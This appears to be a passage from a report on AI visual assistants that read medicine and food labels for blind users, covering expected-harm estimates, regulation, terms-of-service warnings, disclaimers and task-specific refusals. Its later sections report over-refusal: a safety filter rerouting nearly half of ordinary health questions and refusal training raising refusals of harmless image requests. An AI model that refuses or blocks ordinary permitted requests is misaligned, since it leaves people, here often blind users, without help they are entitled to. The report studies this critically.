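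FDA responded by adding a step in the final guidance of May 2026. Under the draft, a new device with any critical task needed a full report with validation testing, in which representative users try the finished device. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the need for this report now also depends on the history and complexity of the user interface and on whether existing controls are adequate. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a new single-use blood lancet, which has critical tasks but needs no new test data in its submission because it is simple and similar devices have been on sale for years. An implanted drug pump whose programming screen changes from monochrome to a colour touchscreen does need new test data.

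This is a sensible way to use severity, because the possibility of serious harm triggers a review that can still conclude that little needs doing. An assistant that reads medicine labels would be more like the pump than the lancet. Its interface seems simple, but a developer may replace the model several times a year. A good safety record with one model is limited evidence about the next.

To exclude far-fetched risks, a developer might require a plausible route to harm that involves one misreading and an ordinary user. Reading the dosing schedule on a methotrexate label meets this test, because the assistant could say "once a day" instead of "once a week" and a new patient could take the drug daily. Reading the flavour on a soup label does not, but reading the allergen list does, so it belongs on the list as a separate subtask.

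### Misuse that a developer should expect

A developer may need to consider the risks of using an assistant with medicines even if it was never meant for them. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. In its 2016 guidance, FDA also asks manufacturers to evaluate such misuse as far as possible, including use by people they did not intend the device for.

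FDA treats "abnormal use" separately. According to the human factors consultancy Research Collective, the guidance's August 2026 revision defines it as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that further changes to the user interface could not reasonably control. Asking an assistant about a pill despite a warning in the terms of use would rarely qualify, because the behaviour is predictable and a developer still has several ways to reduce the risk. Participants in the diary study asked about medicines despite a similar instruction.

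None of this is necessarily legally binding. FDA's guidance is non-binding even for device makers, and most general assistants are probably not medical devices, since US law classifies them largely by intended use. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary of two January 2026 FDA guidances by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, stresses that regulatory risk still depends on intended use and marketing. The guidance on decision-support software exempts some products, but only if clinicians can review the recommendations for themselves, so it offers little help to an app for patients. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that neither document specifically mentions AI.

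An assistant built for blind people is a harder case. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) describes an "electronic vision aid" as a powered device with a sensor that turns images of objects into sound or touch for people with impaired vision. That sounds a lot like a phone app that describes photographs, though it is unclear whether FDA would treat an app this way. Even if it did, FDA's *Product Classification* puts these aids in the lowest-risk class and exempts them from premarket notification, so the developer normally wouldn't file a submission in which the agency could review the critical tasks.

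The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a medical device by what the manufacturer intends the product to do, and its list of medical purposes includes compensating for a disability. An assistant sold as an aid for blind people might therefore come closer to the definition than a general chatbot. The EU's AI Act has its own definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and will require providers of high-risk systems to assess it, but its list of high-risk uses does not include reading labels. In both places, a developer of a general assistant will mostly use these methods by choice.

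### Estimating expected harm

Severity can decide which subtasks need a review, but a developer with limited time also has to know where most of the harm is likely to occur. The injury model given earlier can be extended to cover severity:

H = N × e × u × a × s

N now counts only the questions in a year where a wrong answer would matter, and e is still the share of answers that are wrong. The share of errors that users act on splits into two terms: u, the chance that the user does not notice the error, and a, the chance that they then act on it without an independent check. The last term, s, is the average harm, measured here in days of healthy life lost, and it replaces the chance of injury. Unlike the ratings in a risk priority number, these are quantities with a true zero, so multiplying them is valid.

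Every input in the table is an illustrative assumption except the salad's error rate, which comes from a study. Death counts as 10,000 lost days, or about 27 years. s is an average over everyone who acts on the error, including those who come to no harm.

| Subtask and error | N | e | u | a | s (days) | Errors acted on | H (days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can: wrong flavour | 1,000,000 | 2% | 50% | 90% | 0.001 | 9,000 | 9 |
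| Salad past its expiry date: user told it is safe | 20,000 | 1.67% (measured) | 50% | 90% | 0.2 | 150 | 30 |
| Allergen list: user's allergen left out | 20,000 | 2% | 80% | 50% | 20 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Methotrexate bottle: once a week read as once a day | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Insulin pen: fast-acting read as long-acting | 5,000 | 2% | 20% | 50% | 50 | 10 | 500 |

For the methotrexate, the assistant gives 10 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Users fail to notice 5 of these and act on 4, losing an average of 200 days each time, or 800 days in total. The insulin row is based on the assumption that many people can tell their pens apart by touch.

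The column of errors acted on shows roughly what a developer would learn from complaints, and it is a badly misleading guide to harm. Users act on more than 2,000 times as many soup errors as methotrexate errors, yet the methotrexate errors do about 90 times as much harm.

Which of the two most harmful subtasks ranks first also depends on whether the developer counts total harm or harm per question. The allergen list does the most harm in total because people ask about it often. The methotrexate bottle does the most harm per question, at 0.8 days against 0.16 for the allergen list. Developers can better use the total to decide where engineering work would prevent the most harm, and the figure per question to decide when interrupting a user is worthwhile.

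An average miss rate can hide which people are at greatest risk. Suppose 200 of the methotrexate questions come from new patients, who miss the error 90% of the time, and 800 come from experienced patients, who miss it 40% of the time. The average is still 50%, but the expected harm per question is more than twice as high for new patients as for experienced ones.

### One measured input

The salad's error rate comes from *Visual Language Model-based Food Safety Support for Persons with Blindness* (Hansen, Setia and colleagues, 2025), which tested four AI systems on 120 photographs of fresh and rotten food. For each photograph, the researchers asked, "Is this safe to eat?" The dangerous error is calling rotten food safe.

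| System | Accuracy | Rotten food called safe (of 60) | No clear answer (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 Vision | 84.17% | 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.17% | 12 | 4 |
| VisPercep | 87.50% | 13 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 46.67% | 16 | 44 |

ChatGPT-4 Vision and Gemini were equally accurate overall, but Gemini made twelve times as many dangerous errors. VisPercep was the most accurate of the four systems and still classified 13 rotten items as safe. Anyone choosing between these systems for a blind user would do better to compare dangerous errors than accuracy scores.

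Hansen and colleagues also used 352 images from time-lapse sequences of food spoiling, and relied on the majority view of five people to decide when each food stopped being safe. This time Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT-4 Vision (80.97% against 71.02%), but it again called spoiled food safe more often (20 images against 14). VisPercep made this error 96 times and LLaVA-OneVision 127 times.

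The table of expected harm uses ChatGPT-4 Vision's rate, 1 in 60. This rate applies only to food that has gone off, so N counts only salads past their date, not every salad photographed. The rate is a stand-in because the systems judged food by its appearance and did not read printed dates, and a salad can look fresh while carrying harmful bacteria. Newer models may be better at both judging appearance and reading dates.

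Using LLaVA-OneVision's rate instead raises the salad's expected harm from 30 days to 480. That is about the same as the insulin pen's, but the expected harm from the allergen list is still more than six times as high. Replacing one guess with a measurement can change a row's expected harm sixteenfold, depending on the system tested.

The other inputs are no more certain. If each could easily be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, a row's total is typically uncertain by a factor of about 12 (3 to the power √5), and the ratio between two rows by a factor of about 32. The methotrexate's lead over the soup is large enough to take fairly seriously, but the allergen list's fourfold lead over the methotrexate and the roughly 17-fold gap between the insulin pen and the salad are too small. So it would be a mistake to use this formula to excuse a subtask that could kill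 someone. It would be better to review every critical task whatever its total, and use the estimates to decide which inputs to measure and which subtasks to tackle first.

### Where to draw the line

Once a developer knows which subtasks are dangerous, the assistant has to recognise them when a user asks for them. A task boundary could depend on the object in the photograph, the type of question, the kind of information in the answer, or what the user will do next.

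| Line | Catches | Misses | Limits without need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object: any medicine pack | The methotrexate bottle and the insulin pen, whatever the question | Doses in a hospital letter, loose tablets, the allergen list on a food | "What colour is the cap?" |
| Question: "how much", "how often", "is it safe" | Questions about doses or safety, whatever the object | "Read me this", and descriptions given before any question | "How often should I water this plant?" |
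| Field: strength, frequency, expiry date | A dose in any answer, however the user asked | Warnings and allergens that the assistant left out | A dose read to someone who is throwing the bottle away |
| Next action: swallow, inject, eat, cross the road | All the dangerous subtasks, including street crossing | Actions that the user does not mention or decides on later | Little, if the assistant knows the action |

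A limit based on the type of object is simple to explain and build, because recognising a pill bottle is much easier than reading one. It also works before the user has asked anything. But it treats a jar of vitamins like a bottle of methotrexate, and it doesn't protect someone with a nut allergy.

Setting limits by question matches the risk of harm better, since "how many do I take?" is more dangerous than "what is this?" But people often ask the assistant to read the whole label, which includes the dose even if they don't ask for it specifically.

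With a field line, the assistant avoids this by examining its answer instead of the request. If it is about to give a frequency for a medicine, it can take extra care with that item and read the rest as usual. But the dangerous field depends on the product. It is the frequency for the methotrexate, the name for the insulin pen and the date for the salad, so the assistant has to recognise the object before it knows which fields matter. Recognising the object also helps it catch omissions, which leave nothing in the answer to examine. A medicine label should normally have a name, a strength and directions, so the assistant can notice if its answer lacks one of them. It can't detect a missing warning this way, because many labels have none.

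Whether a misread label injures someone depends most directly on what the user does next. A wrong answer to the same question about the same bottle is harmless while the user is tidying a cupboard but dangerous if they are about to take a tablet. A photograph rarely shows which they are doing. The assistant could ask, but asking every time would be tedious, and a user who is tidying now may remember the answer and act on it at bedtime.

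Developers can make better use of a person's likely next action during design than the assistant can during a conversation. For each field on each kind of object, the team can ask what a person is likely to do after hearing it, and mark the field as critical if a wrong value could lead directly to serious harm. The assistant can then check the object and field against this list instead of guessing what the person intends.

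## Do usage restrictions and warnings keep people away?

Once a developer has marked the dosing frequency on a methotrexate label as a critical field, the easiest response is a usage restriction, which does not change how the assistant reads the label. Several companies that make visual assistants already have such restrictions, so there is some evidence of how people respond to them.

### A ban, and advice for people who ignore it

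Be My Eyes has restricted Be My AI since its test period. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a trial that began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. By September, 16,000 people were taking part and requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers worried that the model made basic errors with misleading confidence. For one tester, its description of a menu included an item that did not exist. Errors became rarer and milder during the trial, but risks remained, so Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on Be My AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. OpenAI also said it did not consider this version of the model fit for any medical function.

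The contract also included the warning. Under Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2023), users agreed not to rely on the AI for medical issues, such as reading a prescription dosage. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in February for new users and in March for existing ones, adds food allergens to the list. Near the top, it also warns plainly against using Be My AI for "medication identification or dosing". Right after the list of prohibitions, the company "strongly" urges anyone who ignores them to have a human review the AI's results before deciding what to do.

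This advice is candid and may be the most useful in the document. Be My Eyes evidently expects people to photograph their medicines anyway, so this is a clear case of foreseeable misuse. But the terms are hard to follow as rules, because one passage prohibits *using* Be My AI for medicines and another prohibits *relying* on it. Someone who has the assistant read a bottle and then phones the pharmacist to check has broken only the first rule.

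Users who follow the advice to ask a human may also break the terms. Another clause bars them from sharing health information through the service, except with a company's support desk or a trusted member of their own private group. A prescription label contains health information, so showing the bottle to one of the app's volunteers, the most obvious people to ask, seems to violate this clause. Any violation formally ends the user's right to use the service.

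On its product page, Be My Eyes promotes Be My AI for "reading labels" and promises "No more guessing". The page doesn't mention medicines, and food tins have labels too, so it doesn't flatly contradict the exception in the contract. But the contract is several thousand words long, whereas the product page is short and written to attract users.

### How other companies word the rule

Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) describes the app as a class I medical device under EU rules, the lowest-risk class. The app therefore comes with formal safety information, including a precaution against using it "in situations where you could be harmed or injured". Taken literally, this rules out most kitchen tasks. The manual also makes users responsible for assessing whether their use could cause unreasonable harm. To assess this for a medicine label, users would need to know how often the app misreads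 one, but the manual gives no error rates. It asks users to report serious incidents to the company and the national authority, which could help both learn about injuries.

Microsoft has also promoted Seeing AI for health products made by Haleon. Its announcement begins with Marc Powell, a blind man who usually has to ask a shop employee to find medicines and read the packaging to him. According to Engadget's *Microsoft's Seeing AI app can scan the boxes of Centrum, Emergen-C*, users scan the barcode on any of more than 1,500 products to hear the details. This should be much safer than having an AI model read the print, because the information is tied to the product code. But the manual's precaution applies to the whole app, so it does not help users choose the safer feature.

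Aira is best known for connecting blind people to human interpreters by video. Its *Our Terms of Service* (2021) allows agents to describe an intersection and report the colour of the light, but forbids them to say whether it is safe to cross, leaving the user to judge. An equivalent rule for medicines would let the assistant read out the printed dose but not say whether that dose was right for the user. It would not prevent the methotrexate error, in which the assistant misreports what is printed.

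General chatbots have broader rules. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, people should not treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. A user who wants a medicine label read could easily conclude that this is irrelevant because they are not asking for advice.

| Product | Closest rule to reading a medicine label | Alternative for the user |
|---|---|---|
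| Be My AI (2026 terms) | No reliance for prescription dosages or allergens | Have a human review the result |
| Seeing AI (2024 manual) | No use where the user could be harmed | Ask a physician for medical advice |
| Aira (2021 terms) | Use at own risk; the company gives no medical advice | Rely on own judgement |
| ChatGPT (2024 terms) | Output is no substitute for professional advice | Consult another source |

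Only the Be My Eyes wording makes it clear that the warning is about the bottle in the user's hand.

### What has to happen for a warning to work

The psychologist Michael Wogalter's communication–human information processing model treats a warning as something that passes through a series of stages, and can fail at any of them. For an assistant's user, five matter most. The person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, care enough to act on it, and be able to do what it asks. The chance that the warning changes someone's behaviour is the product of the chances at each stage:

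P(comply) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(believe) × P(motivated) × P(able)

Each term is the chance of passing that stage for people who have passed the ones before it. If 80% of people get through each stage, only 33% comply. If 2% notice the warning, compliance cannot exceed 2%, however well the company words it. (Some of the others will be careful anyway, but the warning can't take credit for them.)

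Terms of service mostly fail because few people open them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Better drafting could therefore have reached almost none of the shoppers.

Making people look at the terms is not enough either. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-eight percent missed clauses that included giving up a first-born child as payment.

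Neither study was about blind users or physical danger, and people may take more care with an app that reads their post and medicines. Still, a blind user has to listen to the terms or read them in braille, and cannot glance down the page for a bold heading. Be My Eyes marks emphasised passages with asterisks that a screen reader can announce, which helps anyone who opens the terms. Even they may have forgotten the terms months later, when they come home with a new prescription.

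A warning is easier to understand if it names the task, such as "reading a prescription dosage", instead of referring vaguely to "medical issues". Getting people to believe warnings is harder, because each time the assistant accurately describes a menu or a room, a general statement that AI can be wrong seems less urgent.

People may also blame themselves when the assistant is wrong. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people and found that they often attributed errors to their own camera work. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said. Bad photographs do cause many errors, but someone who thinks a good photograph guarantees a correct answer will not take a warning about the model very seriously.

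How motivated people are to follow a restriction depends on what they lose by following it. Many blind people lose the chance to read their own medicine labels without telling a relative or a stranger what they take, while sighted people lose much less.

The alternative matters at the last stage, being able to comply. In *Effects of Cost and Social Influence on Warning Compliance*, Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989) had volunteers mix chemicals under instructions to wear protective equipment. The volunteers were much less likely to wear it if it was further away. By this standard, the best part of the Be My Eyes design is the button that, as OpenAI describes it, lets users leave the AI session and immediately call a human volunteer. Hardly anyone would go to the trouble of seeing a physician just to have a label read.

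Aira has also made it more practical for users to be careful. Its *In Case You Missed It Free Access AI Open to All Explorers* describes a free feature that lets a human interpreter look at the user's AI conversation and judge whether the answer is accurate.

### What users say and what they do

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at people using an assistant under these rules. It studied 11 blind users of Be My AI. Participants first completed five tasks in a laboratory, such as finding an exit door and checking nutrition facts, and learned ways to steer the AI's replies. They then used the app in daily life for ten days, each submitting at least 22 conversations with notes on what they had wanted, and were interviewed afterwards. The researchers analysed 418 conversations, 363 of them from the ten-day period.

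The study was about how people control the assistant's answers and did not test whether restrictions work. But in 9.62% of the diary conversations (about 35), participants asked where something was or how to orient themselves. This comes close to using the app as a mobility aid, which, the researchers point out, its terms exclude.

This is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than it appears. Be My Eyes forbids using the app in place of a cane or guide dog, and one of the searches, for ranch dressing in a refrigerator, didn't break that rule. Finding an exit door is closer to the prohibited use, but the researchers set that task. The 35 conversations are better evidence that it is hard to define exactly what a restriction covers, since locating a door and walking to it are parts of the same activity.

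Participants did avoid some dangerous uses. One said she wouldn't use the app on the street because it would distract her from her surroundings, and another preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her path. Their reasons were about the danger itself, so they might well have behaved the same way if Be My Eyes had no terms.

Two participants told the researchers that they took high-stakes items, especially medication, to sighted people. Yet the diaries show that several participants asked Be My AI for advice on medications, and it directed them to professionals. The paper does not identify who asked, so the two cautious participants may have been among them. Asking for advice about a medicine is also different from having its label read. Neither the interviews nor the diaries establish whether anyone acted on a misreading.

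The diaries probably understate risky use. Participants chose which conversations to submit, knew that researchers would read them, and could leave out anything private. They were not in a hurry in 84.8% of the conversations, and people may be less careful when they are running late and need a tablet.

The study also includes an example of a warning that failed. One participant, who had not used Be My Eyes before, trusted the app's reading of packages because she assumed it "would not invent information". The terms have warned since 2023 that the AI may describe things that do not exist, but she either never read this, forgot it or didn't believe it.

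People who are cautious can still check an answer poorly. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%", and promised to double-check. When describing how they checked objects in general, the same person said they took three or four pictures and believed an answer that came up three times. This can reveal a problem with one photograph, such as glare, but not a misreading that the model makes every time, as happened with the three pills in the study by Sheikh and colleagues. Some participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study compared the answers of several AI tools when the stakes were high. That is better than asking one tool again, but different tools can still make the same mistake with the same smudged word.

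Many people do not seem to avoid these tasks. Nearly half of the respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues mostly or always used AI alone to read medicine labels, and participants in Gonzalez Penuela's diary study asked about medicines despite the researchers' instruction about critical decisions. The survey covered several products with different rules, so it does not measure compliance with any one product's rules. Measuring a restriction's effect would require comparing similar users with and without it, which neither study did. Still, their results make it unlikely that current restrictions keep most people away.

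### Warnings inside the answer

A developer could instead put the warning in the answer, where the user is much more likely to see it when it matters. Chatbots used to do this more often for medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated its limits, for example by saying that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the single 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

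Disclaimers on medication questions, by contrast, were rare from the start, so they did not disappear as models improved. The 2022 model included one in just 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, or one answer in 300, and the 2023 and 2025 models included none. Medication questions had the lowest overall rate of the five categories, at 2.5%, compared with 14.1% for symptoms and treatment.

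Sharma and colleagues also tested answers about mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the share with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is doubtful because they also report rates between 26% and 69%, depending on the type of image, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models. Even if the other three gave almost no disclaimers, a simple average would be about 10%. The decline is probably real but smaller than reported.

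The models were also tested through programming interfaces, which leave out anything a company adds to the screen, such as the note ChatGPT has displayed saying that it can make mistakes. Regular users soon learn to ignore such a note because it never changes.

A later study seems to contradict this decline. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 227 real patient questions. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, and the advice was firmer in more urgent cases. The results differ largely because Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and a model can give that advice to nearly everyone without saying that it might be wrong.

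Neither result covers someone who wants a label read. Reis used only questions about undiagnosed symptoms, and excluded people already in treatment and any question that depended on an image. Reis would have excluded a user asking about a methotrexate bottle on all three grounds. "How do I take this?" also doesn't sound urgent, so an assistant that matched its warnings to how urgent a question sounds could well give none.

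A familiar warning is harder for a listener to skip than for a sighted reader, because the listener has to wait for it to finish or interrupt the speech and perhaps miss something important. In the diaries that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected, the assistant's replies had a median length of 160 words per conversation, compared with 10 for the user's side. Participants complained about irrelevant detail and found ways to cut it. One repeatedly told the app to describe a single thing "and nothing else around it", an instruction that might also remove the warning.

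### Do disclaimers make people rely less on wrong answers?

Randomised experiments suggest that warnings can keep people from relying on AI advice, though not very selectively. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people either logic questions from a law school admission test or pictures in which they had to estimate a number. Participants answered each question alone, received advice from an AI model, and then answered again. One group saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, while others saw advice with its uncertainty highlighted or advice that left the answer implicit. These interventions reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow the advice.

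*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

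Both experiments showed participants the warning directly, so the results are evidence about warnings in answers, not terms of service. The participants also had no medicine to take and no reason to fear missing a dose. A blind user at home risks more from a wrong answer but often has no easy way to check it.

Selectivity matters because most answers are right. Suppose 1,000 people ask how often to take a medicine, the assistant gets 1% of the answers wrong, and half of the people who get a wrong answer would act on it without a warning. Five people then take the medicine too often or too rarely. If a warning on every answer cuts the share who act on a wrong answer to 40%, it prevents one of those five errors. If it also puts off 5% of the 990 people who got a correct answer, about 50 people have to find the answer some other way or go without it.

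The numbers are invented, but the same kind of imbalance occurs whenever most answers are correct. With an error rate of e, a warning on every answer reaches (1 − e)/e people with a correct answer for each person with a wrong one, or 99 to 1 in this case. The warning is clearly worthwhile if the 50 people all call a pharmacist, which takes each of them a few minutes, but it may do more harm than good if several of them skip an important dose. The balance also worsens as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. Warnings would be much more useful if the assistant gave them mainly when its answer was likely to be wrong.

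### Honest notice and shifted blame

Restrictions are still worth having. Be My Eyes states that its services "have not been tested or approved" for critical, high-risk uses, and people deciding whether to trust the app with their medicines ought to know this. A short list that names dosages and allergens also helps them see which questions to save for a human. Instructors who teach blind people to use phones could build a lesson around the list, and the lesson would reach more people than the contract does. It could cover what to do instead and let users practise it before they need it.

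The case against relying on restrictions is that they move responsibility to the user, who is least able to detect the error. If the assistant misreads the methotrexate label and the user takes the tablets daily, the user has also broken the rules by asking it to read the label. Someone who already tends to blame their own photography might not report the injury, and the developer would lose evidence it needs to fix the fault. A restriction can also replace testing, because a company that has banned a task has less reason to measure how badly the assistant performs it, even though people keep using the assistant for it.

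A ban that offers no alternative also doesn't help a person who needs to read a bottle's label and has nobody to ask. That person may obey the ban and guess what the label says.

The legal effect of these contracts is less certain than their wording suggests. Be My Eyes has users waive all claims over the AI's output, limits liability to $10,000, and sends disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. Aira limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Both companies acknowledge that local law may override some of these limits, and it often does. In the UK, a business cannot use a consumer contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It bars companies from contracting out of liability to an injured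 person and requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective.

A specific warning may help a company argue that the user knew the risk. But a sentence urging people who ignore the restriction to seek human review could help the injured person, because it is written evidence that the company expected people to use the app to read their prescriptions.

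## Refusing one task inside a general assistant

A usage restriction protects only people who know about it, whereas a task-specific refusal applies to everyone because the assistant withholds the answer. However, the assistant must work out whether a request concerns a medicine, often from a single photograph, and the refusal also blocks answers that would have been correct.

Current models seldom refuse medical questions on their own. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly declined 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. The questions were typed and included no photographs. In the diary study, GPT-4o also read out medical labels, though inconsistently. A developer who wants the assistant to refuse to read medicine labels will probably have to add that behaviour.

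### Recognising a medicine request

The evidence can come from the photograph, the question or the earlier conversation. An image detector can recognize the shape of a pill bottle, or text recognition can find words such as "tablets" and "mg" in the picture. OpenAI used text recognition in GPT-4V, the model behind the first version of Be My AI, to extract any writing from users' images and then scored that writing for harmful content.

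Sometimes the question alone identifies a medicine request, as with "how many of these do I take?", but the system can't interpret "and the other one?" without the previous photograph. It therefore combines the evidence into a score and compares it with a threshold. Above the threshold, the assistant declines, answers in part or hands the user over to a person. A lower threshold catches more medicine requests but also more harmless ones.

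A developer can make a general assistant refuse one task by putting the rule in the model's standing instructions, training the model to follow it, or enforcing it with separate software. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a decision-support system for clinicians in poorly equipped settings, argues for separate software. The system's code checks the clinician's typed question before the model receives it and refuses requests for drug doses. It refuses only if the question contains both a word that makes a request and a word that indicates a hazard, so a clinician can mention that a patient received 500 mg of an antibiotic without triggering a refusal. In a test of 21 questions, it correctly refused 9 and correctly passed 12.

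Code like this is easy to test and stays the same when the developer replaces the model. However, 12 harmless questions are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The method also relies on typed words. When someone photographs a bottle and asks "how do I take this?", the hazard is in the picture, and recognising it requires an image model, which also makes errors.

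### Photographs that are hard to classify

Suppose a user photographs the kitchen worktop to find the can opener, and a bottle of methotrexate is next to the kettle. A medicine-pack detector will flag the bottle, although the user hasn't asked about it. Refusing to describe the kitchen would be absurd, since the assistant can say where the can opener is and mention a pill bottle without reading its label.

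Many assistants describe a photograph as soon as they receive it. If a methotrexate label fills the frame, the first description may include "take four tablets once a day" before the user asks anything. A rule that screens only questions would come too late. The developer has to screen the image first, or check the draft description before the phone speaks it.

A detector trained mostly on American pill bottles could easily miss a foreign blister pack, a strip of foil with no pharmacy label and an unfamiliar brand name, possibly in another script. The assistant may also read such a pack less accurately than a familiar one, in which case the refusal would fail where it was most needed.

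A detector will tend to make the opposite error with a vitamin jar, treating it as a medicine because it has the same shape as a medicine bottle and much of the same wording, including "take one tablet daily". Refusing to read the jar would usually protect nobody. But a developer can't exempt all supplements, because iron tablets can poison a small child.

### Why a good detector still refuses so many harmless requests

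Medicines make up a small share of what people photograph, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Let b be the share of photographs that concern a medicine, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of medicine requests it catches) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests it stops). The number of harmless requests refused for each medicine request caught is

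f(1 − b) / (s × b)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 photographs show medicines, and the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 190 of the 200 medicine requests. It also stops 490 of the other 9,800 requests, which are harmless, so nearly three quarters of all refusals are mistakes.

| False-alarm rate | Medicine requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Harmless refusals per catch |
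|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 490 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 190 | 98 | 0.5 |
| 0.2% | 190 | 20 | 0.1 |

These rates are invented, but they show how accurate a detector must be. It can wrongly flag at most about two in every thousand harmless photographs if it is to refuse only one harmless request for every ten medicines it correctly detects.

Restricting the refusal to the most dangerous drugs doesn't necessarily help. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a drug as dangerous as methotrexate, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate refuses about 105 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. A narrow rule is worthwhile only if the detector also makes far fewer false alarms.

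Refusals, like a warning on every answer, mostly affect people whose answer would have been correct. If the assistant misreads 5% of medicine labels, it would have misread only 9 or 10 of the 190 caught requests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the assistant refuses 680 requests to prevent those misreadings. Even a perfect detector would refuse 20 people for each misreading it prevented.

Filters can also raise more false alarms on some topics than on others. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues tested a real filter of this kind in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The filter looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but the filter rerouted 243 of the 500 ordinary health questions the researchers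 entered (48.6%).

Both figures can be right, because Anthropic counted sessions of every kind and the researchers asked only about health. Their sample was the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, but adjusting for the mix of questions in the full collection barely changed the result. The second model may have answered, so the result is also not a refusal rate. A medicine detector's 5% average could likewise hide a much higher rate for vitamins, toiletries and eye drops, and the people who photograph those most often would get most of the unnecessary refusals.

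Users would struggle to predict which questions such a filter would reroute. It rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure. It also rerouted 63.1% of questions about prognosis or severity and only 1 of 55 about diagnosis or treatment, though the wording of those questions may explain much of the difference. In another 21 cases, the answer stopped partway. For a medicine label, that could be worse than no answer, because the user might hear the number of tablets but not how often to take them.

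### Over-refusal in vision-language models

A developer might train the model to refuse medicine requests instead of using a separate detector. Benchmarks of over-refusal suggest that this training can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to refuse certain harmful requests about images. They included harmless examples in the training to prevent over-refusal. The model refused at most 5.3% of new harmless requests that resembled the training examples. On MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless requests with images that tend to provoke refusals, its refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. They also cite results for two earlier training methods, which raised a related model's rate from 21% to 64% and 95%. A developer who trained a model to refuse questions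 about medicine doses and tested it only on photos of bathroom shelves could miss new refusals of other harmless requests.

A visual assistant receives a photograph with nearly every request, so its developer needs to measure refusals with photographs attached. Tests with typed questions alone are not a reliable substitute. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave 17 open models 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky, with and without a plain white image. Adding the image raised one model's refusal rate from 40.0% to 74.1% and cut another's from 22.9% to 3.0%. Ordinary photographs mostly had similar effects.

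Text inside an image can also trigger a refusal. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) showed 18 models images of written instructions and asked only for a description. Seventeen of the models refused less than 2% of the time when the instructions were benign. When the instructions were harmful, GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the requests and GPT-4.1 refused 70.4%. Such refusals are a problem for blind people, who may need to know that a letter contains a threat.

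None of these benchmarks tested medicine labels, and most of the models are small or have newer versions. The near-zero refusal rates for benign text are encouraging because they suggest that ordinary print does not trigger refusals by itself. Unnecessary refusals are likely to begin when a developer trains a model to treat some ordinary print as dangerous.

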